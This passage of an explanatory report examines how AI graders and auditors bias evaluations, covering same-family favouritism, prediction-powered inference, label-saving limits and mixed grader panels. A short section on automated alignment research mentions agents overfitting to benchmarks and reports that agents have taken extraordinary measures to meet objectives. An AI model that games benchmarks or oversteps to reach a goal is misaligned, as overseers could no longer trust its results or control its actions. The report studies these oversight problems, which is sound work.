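| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% | Qwen2.5-72B |

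Wang and colleagues conclude that the auditor should come from a different family, but their averages don't support a general rule. The same-family auditor did better than four of the five auditors from other families, even though it reviewed the work of a weaker model. Because the audited model changed along with the auditor's family, the comparison doesn't show whether sharing a family helps or hurts. To isolate the effect of family, the researchers would need a second Qwen model of similar strength to audit Qwen2.5-72B.

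The best auditor also depended on the cue. When the cue cited experts, GPT-4o raised accuracy from 66.5 to 82.8 percent. When users stated their own opinion, GPT-4o lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5 to 64.0 percent, while GLM-5 raised it to 89.0 percent. Choosing the auditor by the type of cue gave 88.4 percent accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 80.5 percent for Qwen alone. But this requires knowing in advance how a question might mislead the model.

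Kimi-K2.5's result is the strangest. With the cue about majority opinion, Qwen was right 83.0 percent of the time and Kimi, answering alone, 87.5 percent. When Kimi audited Qwen's answers, accuracy fell to 40.0 percent. Accepting every answer from Qwen would have scored 83.0 percent, so deference can't explain the drop. Kimi must have overturned many correct answers or failed to give its own in a usable form. A model's own resistance to misleading cues did not predict how well it would audit another, so a developer would have to test the actual pair.

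### AI agents that repair other models

Some oversight work goes beyond grading. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents invent ways to correct misbehaviour in small open models. The agents chose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

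The agents tried to improve scores on public safety benchmarks, while other tests checked that the repaired models kept their general abilities. The agents could run an experiment, look at the score and try again. This process helps them make progress, but it also makes it easy to overfit, meaning to find changes that suit one benchmark and little else.

The researchers therefore withheld three kinds of test from the agents. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods also improved scores on the withheld alignment benchmarks. These methods worked in Petri, an open-source tool that puts a model through long, adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had practised on.

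For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the safety gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model started at 60 out of 100, closing 85 percent of the gap would take it to 94, and closing 20 percent would take it to 68. The agents reached their result through repeated testing, so the comparison may reflect the number of attempts as much as the quality of the ideas.

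These held-out tests make it unlikely that the agents had only exploited quirks of particular benchmarks. They protect less well against errors that Claude shares with the graders. A grader has little influence on a benchmark with fixed answers, but many tests of deception or sycophancy need a model to judge free text, and Petri uses one to score its conversations. If that model is also a Claude model, the same family designs the fix and judges whether it worked, and both the agents and the grader could miss some kinds of deception. Scoring the same conversations again with an unrelated model, and having people read a sample, would show how much of the improvement depends on what Claude counts as deception.

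Outsiders may also struggle to follow how agents reached a result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies of automated alignment research at Arcadia Impact, and calls for better tools to inspect the runs and judge whether their output is useful. It notes that the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic have all recently reported agents that took extraordinary measures to meet an objective.

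### Judging research that has no score

The ten failures suited automated research because benchmarks for them already existed. Much safety research has no benchmark, and someone has to decide which ideas are worth trying. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can make that decision. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety experiments and recorded how often each model chose the one that experienced researchers preferred.

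Claude Fable 5, the highlighted model, matched the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for an experienced human researcher. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would reach 60 percent about once in 25 attempts, so the result is weak evidence that the model has any skill.

The human agreement figure is probably a little higher than it would be for ordinary proposals. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements before settling on final scores, and kept only labels that the researchers gave with strong confidence.

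TASTE also measures agreement with experts, not whether the preferred proposal would have worked. Experienced researchers can share blind spots too, and a model that disagrees with them may be right. Finding out would require carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results, which is far more expensive than asking for opinions. Until then, a developer who trains a model to score well on TASTE would be teaching it the researchers' preferences, much as Xie and colleagues taught their probe GPT-4o's preferences.

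## Correcting a model grader with human labels

Expert labels cost more than a grader's marks, so a developer who doubts a related grader may just have it mark more answers. This makes the score more precise but leaves it just as biased. If people would prefer a student's answers to a larger rival's in 50 percent of comparisons, but a related grader picks them in 56 percent, marking more answers will tend to bring the score closer to 56 percent.

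| Prompts | Grader's win rate for the student | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 46.3 to 65.7% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 52.9 to 59.1% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 55.0 to 57.0% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 55.7 to 56.3% |

Using a hundred times as many prompts cuts the random error to a tenth, because random errors in the verdicts average out. The six points added by the grader's bias remain, because the bias runs in the same direction in every batch. The range still includes the true 50 percent with 100 prompts but not with 1,000 or more, so adding prompts only makes the developer more confident in a wrong result.

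Mistakes by a grader unrelated to the models it scores also bias the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60 percent, while one that is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 24, but the better model still ranks first. A related grader can reverse the order because its error rates depend on which model wrote the answer.

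*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with people 90 percent of the time can still overstate or understate a model's score by 10 points. In one test, Llama-3-70B answered 79 percent of MMLU questions correctly, but grading other models against its answers scrambled the ranking of the top ten. An artificial grader that was right only 60 percent of the time, with random errors, kept the ranking almost intact because its errors affected every model alike.

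### Combining many grader marks with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure the grader's bias and subtract it. Each verdict counts as 1 if the student's answer wins or passes, and 0 otherwise:

corrected score = average grader verdict on the unlabelled answers + average of (human verdict − grader verdict) on the labelled answers

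The corrected score is the grader's biased score on the large set minus an estimate of that bias, which comes from answers that both people and the grader have judged. Suppose the student scores 56 percent under the grader on 10,000 unlabelled comparisons. On 200 labelled comparisons, it scores 57 percent under the grader and 51 percent under people. The estimated bias is 6 points, so the corrected score is 50 percent. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the student's answers, or the correction may not apply to the rest.

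A weight *w* controls how much the grader contributes:

corrected score = human average + *w* × (grader's average on unlabelled answers − grader's average on labelled answers)

Setting *w* = 1 gives the first formula, and setting *w* = 0 leaves out the grader. The bracket estimates how unusually good or bad the labelled sample was for the student. In the example, the grader's figure for the student was one point higher on the labelled sample than elsewhere, so the human figure of 51 drops to 50. The grader's bias is in both of the grader's averages, so it cancels out whatever the weight.

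The best weight is the one that leaves the least random error. When grader verdicts are plentiful, their average on the unlabelled answers hardly varies, so nearly all the error comes from the *n* labelled answers. Let σₕ and σ𝓰 be the standard deviations of the human and grader verdicts, and ρ the correlation between them:

variance = (σₕ² − 2*w*ρσₕσ𝓰 + *w*²σ𝓰²) ÷ *n*

This is smallest when *w* = ρσₕ ÷ σ𝓰, which gives σₕ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ *n*. Human labels alone would give σₕ² ÷ *n*. Dividing the second by the first gives the saving:

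saving in labels = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, the saving is 1 ÷ 0.75, or 1.33, so 75 labels combined with the grader's verdicts give as precise an estimate as 100 labels alone. With ρ = 0.8, it is 1 ÷ 0.36, or 2.78, so only 36 labels are needed. More grader verdicts can't raise the saving above these values. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with the same random samples, as long as the verdicts are binary and the method doesn't model how they depend on the question.

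The number of human labels a grader saves depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human labels, which can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose a student is right 90 percent of the time, and a grader accepts a random 90 percent of its answers. The grader agrees with the human labels 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of the time, and its average verdict matches the student's true accuracy. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are correct, so ρ is 0 and it saves no labels. A grader also saves no labels when the student has learned to persuade it every time.

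The corrected score is only as accurate as the human labels. Crowd workers rated imitations of ChatGPT highly even when the facts were wrong, and a correction based on their ratings would reproduce that mistake. The method also corrects only the average score, not the scores of individual answers, so it can't fix errors in the rewards used to train a student model.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues asked how much this method can save when the model being graded is at least as good as its grader. Their main result requires that

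0.5 ≤ grader's agreement with the true verdicts on this model's answers ≤ model's true score

If the grader judges answers correctly no more often than the model answers correctly, ρ² is at most 0.5, and the grader can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of two, however many answers it marks. This condition matches the everyday meaning of "no more accurate than the model" only where judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

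The saving is limited when the student's errors are no more common than the grader's. For example, a student gets 90 of 100 questions right, and its grader misjudges 10 of the 100 answers. In the best case, the grader catches all 10 of the student's mistakes and wrongly rejects 10 good answers. Half of its rejections are then wrong, ρ² is 0.44 and the saving is 1.8. If the grader instead misses five mistakes and wrongly rejects five good answers, the saving falls to 1.25.

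The limit is even lower if the grader uses its own answers as the key on yes-or-no questions, and the student correctly answers every question the grader does, plus some others. Whenever the two disagree, the student is right and the grader is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving then can't exceed a factor of 1.125. The grader also ranks such students in reverse order, because the better ones disagree with it more often.

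In their experiments, the saving on MMLU exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 graded the somewhat weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the saving came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each answer, instead of a yes or no, increased the saving a little, to slightly above two for Llama-3-70B.

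### When a small student escapes the limit

A large grader of a small student often doesn't meet the condition, because it judges the student's answers more reliably than the student produces them. Dorner and colleagues show that the limit then becomes 2 ÷ ε, where ε is the grader's error rate divided by the student's. If the student gets 40 percent of questions wrong and the grader misjudges 10 percent of the student's answers, ε is 0.25 and the limit rises to eight.

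The actual saving is usually well below the limit. Suppose a student model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the grader accepts all 60 correct answers and 10 of the 40 wrong ones, so that all its errors favour the student. The raw score is 70 percent instead of 60, a large bias, but ρ is 0.80 and the saving is about 2.8. The grader is still worth using because a bias this consistent is easy to correct.

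If the student later gets 95 answers right and the grader still misjudges 10, the limit of two applies again. Even if the grader catches all five mistakes and its errors are all false alarms, the saving is only a factor of 1.4. A specialized student can reach this point while still much smaller than its grader, at least within its own subject.

Phi-4 might be an example, since it beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA, where it answered 56.1 percent of the questions correctly. If GPT-4o graded those answers without the answer key, the limit would apply only if no more than 56.1 percent of its verdicts were right. GPT-4o's verdicts could be right more often than its own answers, because it can correctly reject a wrong option after choosing a different wrong one. In other tasks, such as writing children's stories, judging can be much easier than doing, so the limit doesn't necessarily apply when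 a student writes better than its grader.

The grader also saves few human labels when two models are close in quality, but for a different reason. On MT-bench, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70 percent of the time when the models were of similar quality. If people and the grader each split their votes evenly between two such models, 70 percent agreement means a correlation of only 0.4, so the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of only 1.19.

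### Labels from one model can mislead about another

An older correction works from the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. For a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a raw score of 60 percent is corrected to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50 percent.

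In this example, the older formula uses labels less efficiently. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect labelled answers and unlimited grader marks, its margin of error is about 9 points. A random sample of 200 human labels would have a margin of 7 points without any grader, and prediction-powered inference would reduce that to 5.5. With the older formula, however, a developer can measure the grader's error rates once and reuse them for other models. This works if the rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, which is not the case when a grader favours some models.

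In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested the shortcut on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two graders read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right option. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in biology, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
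|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates measured on Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, labels from both models | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw marks made the smaller model look better than the larger one, although the smaller model was worse. Correcting both models' marks with the graders' error rates on Qwen's solutions made this error two to three times as large. The Gemma and Mistral graders both accepted at least 97 percent of Qwen's correct solutions but only about 75 percent of Gemma's. A preference for models from the same family can't explain this, since the Gemma grader rejected Gemma's correct solutions about as often as the Mistral grader did.

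Prediction-powered inference used the same total number of labels, split between the two models, and correctly identified which model was ahead, but it overstated the lead. These graders were so poor at judging Gemma's answers that the method gave their marks little weight and relied mainly on the labelled questions, which may have suited Gemma unusually well. In mathematics, where the two models were practically tied, Qwen led by about 4 points in the raw marks and by less than 1 in the corrected estimates.

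Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the score:

adjusted limit = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × original limit

Suppose a model is allowed to fail 5 percent of the time, and the grader detects 80 percent of failures but also flags 10 percent of good answers. The model should pass if the grader flags fewer than 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95, or 13.5 percent, of its answers. If the grader misses more failures when grading a related model, a detection rate measured on other models would set this limit too high, and a model that fails more than 5 percent of the time could pass.

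### Remedies tried on GPT-4's students

Other remedies try to change the grader's individual verdicts. Li and colleagues tested five of them on comparisons that people had already judged, involving GPT-4 and its students, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured the remaining favouritism as follows:

error bias = share of the rival's rightful wins that the grader gave to the favoured side − share of the favoured side's rightful wins that it gave to the rival

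If the grader wrongly takes away 30 percent of the rival's wins and 12 percent of the favoured side's, the error bias is 18 percentage points.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the grader against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before grading | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

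Contextual calibration estimates the bias from similar held-out examples and adjusts each verdict accordingly. Applying the same correction to every comparison did worse than making no correction. This is plausible if the bias varies by subject, as Li and colleagues found when they compared mathematics with programming. Paraphrasing also failed, which is more surprising because removing style had reduced leakage in their other experiment. But that experiment measured disagreement between graders, while this one compares a grader's verdicts with people's.

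Li and colleagues call these results preliminary and report neither the number of comparisons nor margins of error, so the differences of a point or so may be due to chance. They also describe the favoured side in two ways, as a student of GPT-4 and as GPT-4 itself competing against a student. The second description would make this a test of self-preference. A low error bias also doesn't guarantee good verdicts, since a grader that flips a coin would score zero.

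Soumik instead measured agreement with people. Asking in both orders, with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 points to 69.5 percent and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not clearly improve. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) likewise found that correcting a cheap grader was more cost-effective than paying for a leading one when the aim was to find the top items in a ranking. Improving a grader's verdicts complements human labels, because fewer labels are needed when the verdicts correlate more closely with people's judgments.

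### Separate graders and mixed panels

Another remedy is to use one model to supervise training and a different one to give the final scores. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) did this for a ranking task. One grader supplied the training labels for a teacher, a smaller student learned from the teacher, and a second grader tested both. The student scored 0.771 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and the teacher scored 0.577. The paper suggests the teacher had learned the first grader's quirks, while the student lacked the capacity to copy them. A small model can therefore beat its teacher under a separate grader, though the two graders may still have shared training data.

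Averaging the scores of a mixed panel reduces the effect of any one grader's favouritism. If one of three graders adds 12 points to its own student's win rate and the other two are unbiased, the panel's average is 4 points too high. Li and colleagues' comparison with people shows how this works in practice and where it fails.

| Students compared | People | Average of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama |
|---|---|---|
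| GPT-4o's against Gemini's | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| Llama's against Gemini's | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o's against Llama's | 62.0% | 72.0% |

In the first two rows, the average is much closer to people's verdicts than Gemini's verdicts were, which were off by 13 and 19 points. In the third row, all three graders rated GPT-4o's student higher than people did, so averaging didn't help, though part of that 10-point gap may be chance. Still, a panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in four of five graders.

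As Kohli found with nine graders, adding more soon stops helping because their errors overlap. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured this on three sets of language questions that many people had labelled. They compared how the votes of 32 models were distributed with how people's labels were distributed:

human equivalents = expected squared error of one random human label ÷ squared error of the panel

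The panel was worth 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human labels per question on the three sets. Adding any number of graders of the same kind would raise these figures only to an estimated 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two of them with models ranked 15th to 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and matched the distribution of human labels better. The strong models they removed had mostly duplicated the others' errors. A developer can also use a panel's average as the grader's mark in prediction-powered inference, so that human labels correct the bias the whole panel shares.
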